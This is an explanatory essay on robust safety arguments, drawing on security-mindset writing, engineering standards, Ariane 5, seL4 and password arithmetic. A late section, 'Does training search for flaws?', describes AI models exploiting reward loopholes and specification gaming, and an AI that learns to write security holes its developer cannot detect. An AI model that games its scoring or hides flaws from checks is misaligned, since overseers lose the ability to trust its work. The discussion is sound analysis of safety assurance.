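# What makes a safety argument robust

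## Safety arguments and the five tests of robustness

A safety argument is a chain of reasoning from assumptions and evidence to the claim that a system or plan is safe. Engineers have written such arguments for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, and since about 2024 researchers and developers have been adapting the practice to AI systems. A safety argument gives a positive reason to believe that serious harm will not happen. A report that people looked for dangers and found none is weaker, because their search may have been unable to detect dangers that existed.

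In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety engineering at the University of York, complain that much writing about AI safety presents a system as safe because its developers could not find anything wrong with it at release. They contrast this with aviation, where an airline trusts an engine because engineers made decisions throughout development that lower the chance of harm, not merely because test flights ended without a crash. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many in that process.

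A search that finds no failures can prove very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, shows this with some arithmetic in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a chance of about 10⁻²³⁰⁰ of being a bad one. Somebody who tried a billion random inputs a second for ten billion years would test about 3 × 10²⁶ of them and almost certainly see nothing wrong. But an attacker who understands the program does not pick inputs at random, and might construct a bad one in an afternoon.

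A search that finds no flaws can still be part of a positive argument if its author also claims that the search would have found a flaw had there been one. That claim is false for the random tests above, but close to true for an inspector who checks each of the forty bolts on a footbridge for looseness with a wrench. This also limits the complaint that Feakins and colleagues make. A developer who tests a model for a dangerous ability, and also argues that the tests would have revealed it, has given a positive reason whose strength depends on that second claim.

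### The parts of an argument

Suppose that a parent asks whether a birthday cake is safe for a child with a peanut allergy. The baker could reply that several such children have eaten her cakes and none fell ill. Or she could argue as follows:

1. Everything in the cake came from an ingredient in the recipe or from a tool or surface that touched the cake.
2. No ingredient in the recipe contains peanut.
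3. No tool or surface that touched the cake had peanut on it.
4. Therefore the cake contains no peanut.

Lines 1 to 3 are the premises, the claims the reasoning starts from, and line 4 is the conclusion. All three premises are also assumptions, because the conclusion relies on them and nothing in the argument proves them. The baker can offer evidence for them, meaning observations or records that support a claim. For example, the labels on the packets are evidence for line 2. But evidence depends on further assumptions, in this case that the manufacturer printed the labels correctly.

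An argument is valid when true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. The baker's argument is valid, but it would not be without line 3, because peanut could then have arrived on a knife. Logicians call an argument sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. If a helper spread the icing with a knife from the peanut butter jar, the baker's argument is still valid but not sound. She can check validity by reasoning alone, but to check soundness she also has to find out which knife the helper used.

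Line 4, "The cake contains no peanut", also doesn't fully answer the parent's question. To conclude that "the cake is safe for this child", we must also assume that the child reacts to nothing else in it.

A safety case is a document that sets out such an argument, with its structure and evidence, for a stated system, use and setting. Feakins and colleagues date its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The UK Ministry of Defence asks that the case be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given application in a given operating environment. AI researchers have borrowed the idea in a more limited form, mostly to mean a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. In the older industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and keep revising it until they retire the system. A written argument can still be a poor one,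 and safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision.

### From finding flaws to removing assumptions

The tests for a good safety argument come from computer security. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. His example is a toy ant farm sold without ants. The buyer fills in a card with an address, and the company posts the ants. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anybody he named. Several readers replied that good engineers study failure too. One of them, Pat Cahalan, argued that most engineers study accidental failures, while security professionals study failures that somebody causes deliberately.

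Yudkowsky thinks that this skill has two halves and that people who have the easier one tend to overlook the other. He calls the easier half "ordinary paranoia", in which a programmer imagines attacks, including clever and strange ones, and blocks each one. The harder half is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions. He says the division is his own and concedes that the boundary is fuzzy.

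His main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, so he hides it in a special part of the disk and then encrypts it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so the key must be somewhere on the machine, and he hides the key as well. He could go on to use seven keys in seven places, but the extra keys add little because the ways of stealing them are not independent. An attacker who has obtained the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the other keys are on the same disk.

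The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the whole file still does not have the passwords needed to log in. Unlike the ordinary paranoid's design, this one does not depend on keeping the file secret.

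It does assume that nobody can reverse the hash. This is a better assumption than the one it replaces because it concerns a single mathematical function rather than every piece of code that touches the disk. Yudkowsky would still protect the file in case the function has a secret weakness, and he notes that users may choose bad passwords anyway.

A second case, which he takes from the blog Freedom to Tinker, shows the danger of an unexamined assumption. Companies often sent automatic email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, among them bank statements and site information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid asks how likely an attacker is to register the domain, while a person with the deeper skill notices the belief that "replies to this address go nowhere" and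 changes the system so that it no longer depends on that belief.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. He once discussed measuring how fast an AI system was improving itself, so that it would not improve sharply overnight with nobody watching, and the other person answered that such fast improvement seemed unlikely. He replied that nobody should have to guess the speed. The designers should have the system measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the result. A sudden jump is then harmless, provided the measurement and the suspension work.

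The author argues all this by example, in a dialogue where he writes both parts. He offers no data for his claim that people without the deeper skill always fail at securing complex systems. The examples do support a narrower claim. Confidence that a system is secure rests on what he calls a "safety-story", an account of why it is secure, and a designer can improve the system by removing assumptions from that account. For practice, he suggests writing the story down and asking whether one really believes each empirical assumption in it.

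Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), turned this into a checklist. In *Security Mindset*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong that he last edited in February 2022, he concludes that a person could find and patch flaws forever without making a system secure. He writes that a secure system needs a strong positive argument with three features: it makes as few assumptions as possible, each assumption is very certain, and the conclusion is a meaningful security guarantee. Seven months later, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), he extended the list to five features.

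### The five tests

Demski introduces the list with the words "at least", so he does not offer it as complete. He calls a plan robust when the argument for its safety has these properties:

1. The argument clearly states its assumptions. Otherwise it can fail at a point that nobody knew it depended on.
2. Each assumption is as plausible as possible. Any grain of doubt about an assumption is a way for the plan to fail, and this test keeps a weak claim from hiding among strong ones.
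3. There are as few assumptions as possible, which stops many small doubts from adding up to a large one.
4. Each step of the reasoning is sound. Without this, every assumption could be true and the system could still be dangerous.
5. The conclusion is a meaningful safety guarantee. This rules out arguments that prove something true and leave the danger where it was.

Two of the five tests, on stating assumptions and on the quality of the steps, were not in the February list. The requirement for each assumption also changed from "very certain" to "as plausible as possible". The new wording sets no minimum, so the best available assumption can meet it and still be doubtful.

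In the fourth test, "sound" applies to individual steps, not to the whole argument. A step is sound if its conclusion follows from what comes before it, or is made probable by it to a stated degree. The definition includes probable conclusions because Demski allows arguments for them. A step can be sound in this sense even if it starts from a false premise, because the second test deals with the premises.

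None of the five tests can replace the others, as two useless arguments show. The argument "The system is safe; therefore the system is safe" has one openly stated assumption, one valid step, and a very strong conclusion, but the assumption is as doubtful as the conclusion. The argument "Either the system will cause a catastrophe or it will not" is beyond doubt but guarantees nothing. Serious proposals fall between these two, and an author who wants a stronger conclusion usually has to make more assumptions or less plausible ones. A plan can also pass all five tests and fail in practice, since a plausible assumption may turn out to be false.

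In machine learning, "robust" usually describes a model that keeps working when its inputs are unusual or an attacker has tampered with them. Demski uses the word for an argument, or a plan that rests on one. Either the model or the argument can be robust without the other. An image classifier that a few altered pixels can fool is not robust, but there may be a robust argument that it can do no great harm, for instance because it only sorts one person's holiday photographs. A model may also withstand every unusual input its makers have tried, yet they may be unable to explain why it would withstand the next one.

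Demski presents the tests as the goal of a game in which one researcher builds arguments and another tries to break them. He thinks AI safety requires robust plans, though he does not argue the point at length and others dispute it.

### The same demands in engineering standards

Safety engineers arrived at several of these demands independently. The international standards bodies call a documented argument about any property of a system an "assurance case", and a safety case is an assurance case about safety. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary volume of their series, defines an assurance argument as an "artefact that links tangible evidence and assumptions" to give a convincing and valid argument for a claim in a given context, and it explains validity as logicians do.

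Standards for assurance cases called for stated assumptions before the writing on AI did. ISO/IEC (2011), published six years before Yudkowsky's dialogue, required an assurance case to include the "explicit assumptions" underlying its argumentation. The current volume on assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), has authors record assumptions next to each item of evidence, along with the evidence's scope and uncertainty. It also lists places where doubt can enter: the inference from supporting claims to the main claim, the relevance of the context, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence.

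The standards also come close to the fifth test. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property, with limits on the property's value, on the uncertainty, and on the period and conditions for which the claim holds. One of the committee's examples is that the probability of a specific hazard occurring within a year is below 10⁻³. "The system is safe" would not qualify, because it states none of these limits.

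In the same vocabulary, an assurance case, unlike an assurance argument, must be sound as well as valid, so all its premises must be true. Read literally, this definition would leave nobody certain that a document was an assurance case. Under the more practical 2022 volume, the author need only establish the claim to a specified level of confidence, proportionate to the risk reduction the system needs.

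The definitions have no equivalent of the third test, because they don't limit the number of assumptions. The committee says the 2022 volume sets requirements only for an assurance case's structure and terms, not for the quality of its contents. An assurance case could therefore list forty doubtful assumptions and still conform to the standard, but it would fail Demski's second and third tests.

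## Stating every assumption

Demski's first test requires an author to state the argument's assumptions, but an author can easily seem to do this without writing anything useful. For example, an argument that a computer system is secure might list the assumption "The attacker will fail to guess the password." This only restates the hoped-for conclusion, and the only way to check it is to wait and see whether an attacker succeeds.

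A useful assumption makes a factual claim in words that don't depend on what the author wants, and is specific enough that someone could find it to be false. For example, someone who hoped the attacker would win could test the claim "The server rejects a second attempt on the same connection within one second" and would get the same answer as the server's owner.

### The password exercise

Yudkowsky's dialogue, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, ends with an exercise in restating hopes as factual claims. Coral, a security professional, asks Amber, a philanthropist, to write down why she believes that a system is secure. Amber begins with "The login system works to keep out attackers". Coral objects that an assumption should not mention part of the system succeeding or failing. She offers "Nobody can guess the password of any user with dangerous privileges" as a first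 draft and asks Amber why she believes it.

Amber answers that the password is too hard to guess, then that it has high enough entropy, and then that it has sufficient entropy. Each answer fails for the same reason. "Too hard", "enough" and "sufficient" all compare the password with what its owner wants, and Amber has not yet said how hard it is. Coral was hoping for two claims with numbers in them:

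- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy.
- No attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If a computer picks a password at random from 2⁵⁰ equally likely ones, the choice has 50 bits of entropy. Amber points out that "can" still sounds like a hope, so Coral divides the second claim into three:

- The system rejects attempts that come less than one second apart.
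- The attacker keeps trying for less than a month.
- The attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

The dialogue stops there, but its claims are specific enough to calculate with. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds. At one guess per second on each of 300,000 connections, the attacker makes about 7.8 × 10¹¹ guesses, a little under Coral's trillion. If all of the roughly 1.13 × 10¹⁵ possible passwords are equally likely, he has about a 0.07% chance of success, or one in 1,450. Spreading the guesses over many accounts does not improve his chance of breaking into at least one. The owner still has to decide whether 0.07% is low enough, but she can now make that judgement openly.

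The neutral wording also makes gaps easier to see. Coral does not say whether the one-second limit applies to each connection or to each account. The calculation above holds only if it applies to each connection. If it applies to each account, the attacker gets only 2.6 million guesses a month at any one password, however many connections he opens.

A more serious gap is that the limit only slows guesses made through the login page. An attacker who has copied the file of hashed passwords can test guesses against it on his own machine. At a billion guesses a second, he could try all 2⁵⁰ passwords in 13 days. The argument therefore needs either the further claim that no attacker has a copy of the file or much longer passwords.

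Yudkowsky does not want people to perform doubt for its own sake, because sometimes the honest answer to "Do I really believe that?" is yes. He is unsure whether the exercise trains the deeper security skill, and he offers no evidence that it does. He wrote it down because he was attempting something similar for AI. He wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with claims about which settings of a neural network a given training process can reach, and what all those settings have in common. His draft uses letters as placeholders for the properties that matter, and he admits that it still relies too much on the language of goals.

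*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a template for arguing that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe. One premise is that the red team, the people who search for ways to do harm with the system, is "sufficiently competitive" with users at finding them. "Sufficiently" has the same fault as Amber's "sufficient". A developer who used the template would need to replace it with something checkable, such as the proportion of outsiders' methods for misusing earlier models that the red team had found first.

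### What "50 bits of entropy" leaves out

The figure of 0.07% depends on all 2⁵⁰ passwords being equally likely, but Coral's list contains only the weaker claim that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy. Entropy belongs to the way somebody chooses a password, and not to the finished string. The usual measure, Shannon entropy, is an average. If *p* is the probability of each possible password, then

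H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*).

Suppose a user chooses "password" half the time and otherwise picks uniformly from 2¹⁰⁰ other strings. Each of those strings has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰¹. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 101 = 51 bits, so Coral's claim is true. But an attacker who tries "password" first will get in half the time, more than 700 times the calculated rate.

Cryptographers have long known about this problem. In *Entropy Definition*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Kelsey (2006) gave a nearly identical example, in which he would guess an 80-bit key on his first try half the time. He wrote that Shannon entropy is the right measure for compressing data but not for how hard something is to guess.

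The average number of guesses is no better a measure. In the example it is about 2⁹⁸, because the very long searches outweigh the ones that end at once. Joseph Bonneau found neither measure suitable in *The science of password guessing* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2012). In *The science of guessing*, his study of almost 70 million Yahoo! users, he developed measures of the work an attacker needs to break into a given share of accounts.

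Coral's claim needs to limit the probability of the most likely password instead of an average over all passwords. It could read: "Given everything the attacker knows, no password has a probability above 2⁻⁵⁰." An attacker who makes *n* guesses then succeeds with a probability of at most *n* × 2⁻⁵⁰, and the figure of 0.07% is correct again as an upper bound. The clause about the attacker's knowledge matters because a password that looks random may already have leaked from another website. An owner can hardly check this claim while users choose their own passwords, but she can check the code if the system generates them.

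### Ariane 5: a limit carried over from another rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded less than 40 seconds after lift-off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to a number that grew too large. Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's orientation. Their software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, converted horizontal bias, a value related to horizontal speed, into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

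When the value passed this limit, the standby unit shut down, followed about 0.05 seconds later by the active unit. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and reasoned that each of the three was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4, this was true of horizontal bias, one of the unprotected variables, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The engineers had kept it only so that the two rockets would share software.

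Stated neutrally, the assumption would have been "horizontal bias stays below 32,768 for as long as this calculation runs". Anyone with the planned trajectory could have checked it. But the Board found that the source code didn't refer to any justification for leaving the variables unprotected, and concluded that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Board thought that declaring the unit's limits would have shown the mismatch, and that every mission-critical device should have such a declaration.

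Several partners had agreed to leave the variable unprotected, so some people knew about the assumption, but they had not recorded it and the rocket it applied to where a reviewer would find them. An assumption can become false when somebody moves a system to a new setting, and readers who see the original setting written beside the assumption know when to check it again. The Board had the advantage of hindsight, though. Reviewers on a project this size deal with thousands of potential failures, and they might have missed one more line in the documents. So besides better records, the Board wanted the project to check each implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies against the equipment's limits. It also wanted outside reviewers to examine the substance of the arguments, not just confirm that the verifications had been done.

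When the engineers installed a standby unit, they also assumed that failures would come from random hardware faults, which would rarely affect both units at once. But a design error in software that the units share affects both.

### seL4: a proof with a published list

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers have a computer-checked proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they have not proved, including about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They also assume that the hardware works correctly and that no device overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory.

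The developers do not regard these entries as defects. Somebody who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. "The hardware works correctly" is a more definite assumption than "the login system works", because the developers have a formal model of the hardware and assume that the real hardware behaves as the model predicts.

A proof checker also helps an author find unstated assumptions, because it rejects any step that uses a premise the author hasn't supplied, but it cannot find all of them. The developers worked out for themselves which conditions the kernel had to meet for virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from one another. They warn that the checker would not have flagged any condition they missed.

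The developers admit that one assumption on the list is false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The proof does not cover timing channels, in which a program learns something from how long an operation takes, so the developers limit their conclusion to the channels in the model.

The developers have also shortened the list of assumptions. The original proof stopped at the C code, so it assumed that the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, worked correctly. That assumption was doubtful because researchers had found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) removed it by proving, almost automatically, that the instructions the compiler produced from the kernel behave as the C code requires.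 Any mistakes the compiler makes on other programs no longer affect the argument.

In exchange, Sewell and colleagues had to rely on a formal model of ARM instructions and on their own verification tools. This was probably a good trade, because researchers had tested the model extensively against real processors. The version with the full proof also ran 15–20% slower than the standard one. Users still have to trust the compiler on processors that the method does not cover, though researchers later extended it to 64-bit RISC-V, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*.

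### Which assumptions bear the load

A list of assumptions does not show which of them deserve the most attention. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed a method for deciding this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. The method tests whether the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption were false, and whether a plausible event could make it false within the planning period. Dewar's later book of the same title calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it and "vulnerable" if events could overturn it.

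He illustrates this with a plan for dinner on a restaurant's patio. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but much less so if it is for a spouse's birthday. For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planner looks for a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption has become likely to fail. A forecast of rain on Friday morning is a signpost for the assumption of good weather. The planner can also make an assumption more likely to hold, for example by having an unreliable car repaired, or prepare for its failure by arranging to borrow a neighbour's car.

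We can sort the claims in the password exercise in the same way, by supposing that each is false and repeating the calculation:

| If this happens instead | The attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| The attacker continues for two years | 1.7% |
| Users choose "password" half the time | at least 50% |
| The attacker copies the file and tests a billion guesses a second | 100% within 13 days |

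The safety argument therefore depends much less on the claim about the attacker's patience than on the claims about the choice of passwords and the secrecy of the file. The owner can easily monitor the number of simultaneous connections by setting an alarm at 100,000, but may get no warning that the file has been stolen, because the attacker tests his guesses on a machine the owner cannot see.

The most important assumptions may be missing from the written plan. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions behind an Army document on future warfare, eight of which were unstated. Among the examples they print, the only ones they considered arguably important were unstated, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective. They find such assumptions by asking what would make each choice in a plan the right one. For instance, an army that chooses to stress attack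 over defence must believe something about the world that favours attack.

There is little evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two hidden assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. He concedes that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented. Dewar developed the method himself, and his reports include no comparison group. They make it plausible that serious plans rest on unstated assumptions, but they do not show that planners who list those assumptions do better.

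### Where the list can stop

Nobody could write a robust argument if it had to state every assumption. Amber objects that if she keeps asking why she believes each claim, she will end up at the Big Bang and the laws of physics. Dewar notes that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, including that the sun will rise tomorrow.

An author has to decide how far to break each claim down and which claims to list. Coral addresses the first decision when she tells Amber to continue until the claim no longer mentions anybody succeeding or failing. This rule is too lenient, since "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" satisfies it. A better rule is to continue until the claim is neutral, somebody can say how to check it, and dividing it further would change neither the check nor anyone's confidence in the result. For the one-second limit, this means stopping at the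 server's code, without going on to the physics of the server's clock unless an attacker might be able to reset it.

Dewar's two questions can settle which assumptions to list. An assumption belongs on the list if it is load-bearing, meaning the conclusion could fail without it, and vulnerable, meaning something plausible could make it false in the setting and period the argument covers. The assumption that the sun will rise is load-bearing but not vulnerable, so it can be left off.

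This rule is hard to apply because an author can misjudge what is "plausible". The Ariane engineers also believed they had a good reason to leave horizontal bias unprotected. An author can limit the damage by recording the claims she left out, with her reason for each, in a separate list and rereading it whenever the system or its use changes. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to err on the side of inclusion and to look hardest at judgements that their organisation has come to treat as facts, though they say that 2,000 important assumptions is clearly too many. If planners must cut the list of vulnerable assumptions, they should keep those with the highest product of importance and probability of failure, and involve the organisation's leaders in the choice.

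### Assumptions nobody has thought of

No procedure can show that a list of assumptions is complete, but an author can make this problem visible by adding the premise that nothing outside the list would make the conclusion false. The first line of the baker's argument, about where everything in the cake came from, was such a premise. It is often the most doubtful premise in an argument, but people can gather evidence about it. If each of the last three reviewers found a missing assumption, a fourth probably will too. The list is more likely to be complete if ten capable reviewers found nothing missing, although reviewers with the same training may all overlook the same thing.

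Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". This encourages them to mention things that seem too obvious to say, and he reports that people find some of the most critical hidden assumptions this way. Clymer and colleagues propose a more adversarial version for AI. Outside experts would write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, and a regulator would read both, because evaluators who see only the safety case may not notice what it leaves out.

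Realistic tests can also reveal a false assumption before anyone has thought of it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the predicted Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the failure. The testers would not have needed to suspect horizontal bias, only to run the real unit under the conditions it was going to meet. Such tests help much less when the dangerous conditions are as rare as the bad inputs in Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte example and an attacker is looking for them.

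Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking an AI system's safety case after deployment and to revoke the system's certification if new evidence invalidates the case. They expect such evidence because users discover new ways around a system's restrictions, and a system that continues to learn may become more dangerous. Revoking certification helps only if someone discovers the false assumption before it causes serious harm. On Ariane 5, the standby unit failed only a twentieth of a second before the active one, which left no time to respond.

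## How plausible each assumption must be

After listing her assumptions, an author has to decide how far to trust each one. Under Demski's second test, assumptions should be as plausible as possible, but "plausible" can mean several things, and an assumption may be plausible in one sense and implausible in another.

Suppose a woman at a gym assumes that nobody else's key will open her locker. The gym hands out locks at random from 1,000 patterns. A stranger who tries her locker by mistake has a 0.1% chance of opening it, so her assumption is 99.9% probable. In the first sense, "plausible" means probable given what she knows now.

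In the second sense, it means that she has a lot of evidence. She might have got the figure of 0.1% from a label that lists 1,000 patterns, or from a test in which the staff tried 50,000 keys in the wrong lockers and 50 worked. If a stranger's key then opened her friend's locker, she should start to doubt the label. The estimate from the test would barely change, because 51 successes in 50,001 trials is still about 0.1%.

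Even a lot of evidence can suddenly become irrelevant. If the gym replaced its locks last week with a cheap batch that all take the same key, the 50,000 trials tested locks that are no longer there. Similarly, experience with Ariane 4 supported the Ariane engineers' assumption about horizontal bias, but checking the Ariane 5 trajectory would have overturned it. So "plausible" can also mean that new evidence is unlikely to change the verdict.

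Finally, it can mean that the claim stays true when something searches for exceptions. A stranger with one key has a 0.1% chance of opening the locker, but a thief who carries a key of every pattern will open it in at most 1,000 tries.

A safety argument needs assumptions that are probable under the conditions the system will actually meet. For example, if there is a 1 in 200 chance that a thief visits a gym this year, that adds 0.5 percentage points of doubt to an argument that assumes no thief will come, five times as much as one mistaken stranger would add. The author can use the other senses of "plausible" to check this figure, by asking how much evidence supports it, what could overturn it, and whether the dangerous cases will arrive by chance.

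How probable each assumption must be depends on what the author wants to conclude. If she cannot say what would happen when an assumption fails, her argument gives no more confidence in safety than she has in that assumption. To claim less than one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe, she would then need to be at least 99.9% sure of every assumption.

### Chance and search

Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte program misbehaves only on extremely rare inputs. The claim that no random input will make it misbehave is therefore about as certain as a claim can be, but the claim that no attacker will choose such an input may well be false.

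A search can succeed where chance fails because each attempt can show where to look next. For example, a password of ten lower-case letters has about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible values. If the computer checks the letters from left to right and stops at the first wrong one, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. An attacker who can measure this difference can find the first letter in at most 26 tries, then the second, and so on, which takes at most 260 tries in total.

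Any process that systematically selects for certain outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if no person is doing the searching. In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI, the character Coral says security is hard because of "the optimization part", more than because the adversary may be cleverer than the programmer. Yudkowsky therefore advises designers never to run a search that would hurt them if it found something. For instance, an AI system could use only methods that an operator has approved in advance, so nobody has to predict which dangerous methods it might discover.

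People who expect a search also take minor failures more seriously. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, count any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. Even if nobody knows how to steal data with the bug, the crash proves that one of the developers' beliefs about the code was false.

### Does training search for flaws?

Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters in whatever direction improves its score. Like the attacker with the clock, gradient descent gets feedback at each step. Researchers disagree about whether this makes it a search for flaws in the developers' assumptions.

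Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that training an AI to have good values usually involves no intelligence looking for weaknesses. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But Pope considers a training technique that produces an AI with human-compatible values 99% of the time very close to a full solution, because the technique will not cause gradient descent to change how it works.

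Pope accepts that users search for weaknesses after release. ChatGPT behaved well in the vast majority of ordinary conversations. It failed quickly when a clever prompter searched for weaknesses, but it did not steer ordinary conversations towards such failures. Pope also thinks it unreasonable to demand values that no input could overturn. Extreme pain or starvation could make any human act badly, yet we don't conclude that all humans have bad values. He would ask whether an AI moves towards or away from the situations that would corrupt it.

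Pope concedes that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But he argues that this AI does not yet exist when developers choose how to train it, and that they should choose methods that never produce one. He acknowledges that Yudkowsky has the same goal but thinks it is much harder to achieve. *AI safety mindset*, a page on the Alignment Forum, also places the difficulty in configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it is not adversarial, and compares the strain of doing this with that of computer security.

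A forum essay, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, replies that a plan can come under pressure even without an enemy. People who try to train a safe superintelligence rely on assumptions about the data and what the learning process will pick up. If one of these assumptions is false, a learner more capable than its makers may discover this or one of its consequences. The makers would then prefer a weaker learner, because they want it to behave as if their assumptions were true, while training pushes it towards behaviour that fits the facts.

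The essay illustrates this with an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected flour-beetle populations that had few adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might have expected, but others developed more slowly, and in others the adults ate more of the eggs and young. Natural selection isn't an adversary, but it still produced a result that few people would have asked for.

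In another example, a developer rewards an AI for code that performs well and penalises every security hole he finds. If the AI writes a hole that he cannot detect, he gives it the full reward, which reinforces its tendency to write undetectable holes.

One commenter objected that a false assumption can ruin a nuclear reactor, even though a reactor has no understanding. The commenter added that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. The author answered that the assumptions in question are about the learner itself, such as "a system that we train only to predict text will not learn long-term planning".

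Both sides pay too little attention to the score. Gradient descent favours whatever scores better, whether that is a flaw or the truth. Suppose one attempt in a million exploits a mistake in the scoring, and each round of training multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.1 because exploits score higher than honest attempts. After 145 rounds, more than half of attempts are exploits. If exploits score the same as honest attempts, they stay at one in a million, and Pope's description is right.

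By this standard, the example of the undetectable security hole is incomplete. Code with a hidden hole gets no more reward than clean code, so the AI has no incentive to write it unless it is faster or easier to write. It often is, because careful checks take effort. The penalty then removes only the holes the developer can find.

Pope's 99% technique has a similar gap, because its success rate is stable only if its failures do not score better than its successes. He comes close to saying this when he discusses how humans came to like ice cream. He advises developers not to reward an AI for bad actions, but admits that this is hard because they often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know. A 1% failure rate may also be too high when failure is catastrophic. If fifty developers each use the technique once and their results are independent, the chance that at least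 one fails is about 40%.

Weak evidence suggests that more searching finds more flaws. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited loopholes in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned more, though the size of the effect differed substantially between models. The paper also studied search by finished models rather than by the training process, so it does not settle the dispute.

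A safety argument needs to defend the assumption that no bad behaviour that training can reach scores better than the behaviour we want. Training searches for high-scoring behaviour, so it could find a counterexample even if nobody is hostile. An author therefore needs to know how the scoring works, and cannot rely on the fact that nothing has gone wrong yet.

### What a clean test record supports

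For assumptions that nothing searches against, an author can use ordinary tests, and statisticians can say how much a clean record is worth. Suppose that a system fails in a proportion *p* of its uses. It passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, we set this probability at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

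After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so a million uses could still bring 300 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. A system with a failure rate above the bound would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least one test. The probability that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000 may not be 95%, because it also depends on what was known before the tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies how to certify the risk of AI agents, traces such bounds to papers from 1934 and 1983.

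The rule requires the tests to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one question may amount to little more than one test. The tests must also be representative, meaning that they resemble a random sample of real uses.

Even when both conditions hold, tests can miss failures that users will encounter, because a model often answers orders of magnitude more queries after release than during evaluation (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). A model that fails once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests in an evaluation, but it will fail about 1,000 times over 100 million uses.

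If one failure would be a catastrophe, the developer needs far more tests. For a 99% chance of no failure in a million uses, the failure rate has to be about one in 100 million or lower. Showing this by the 3/*n* rule takes roughly 300 million tests without a failure.

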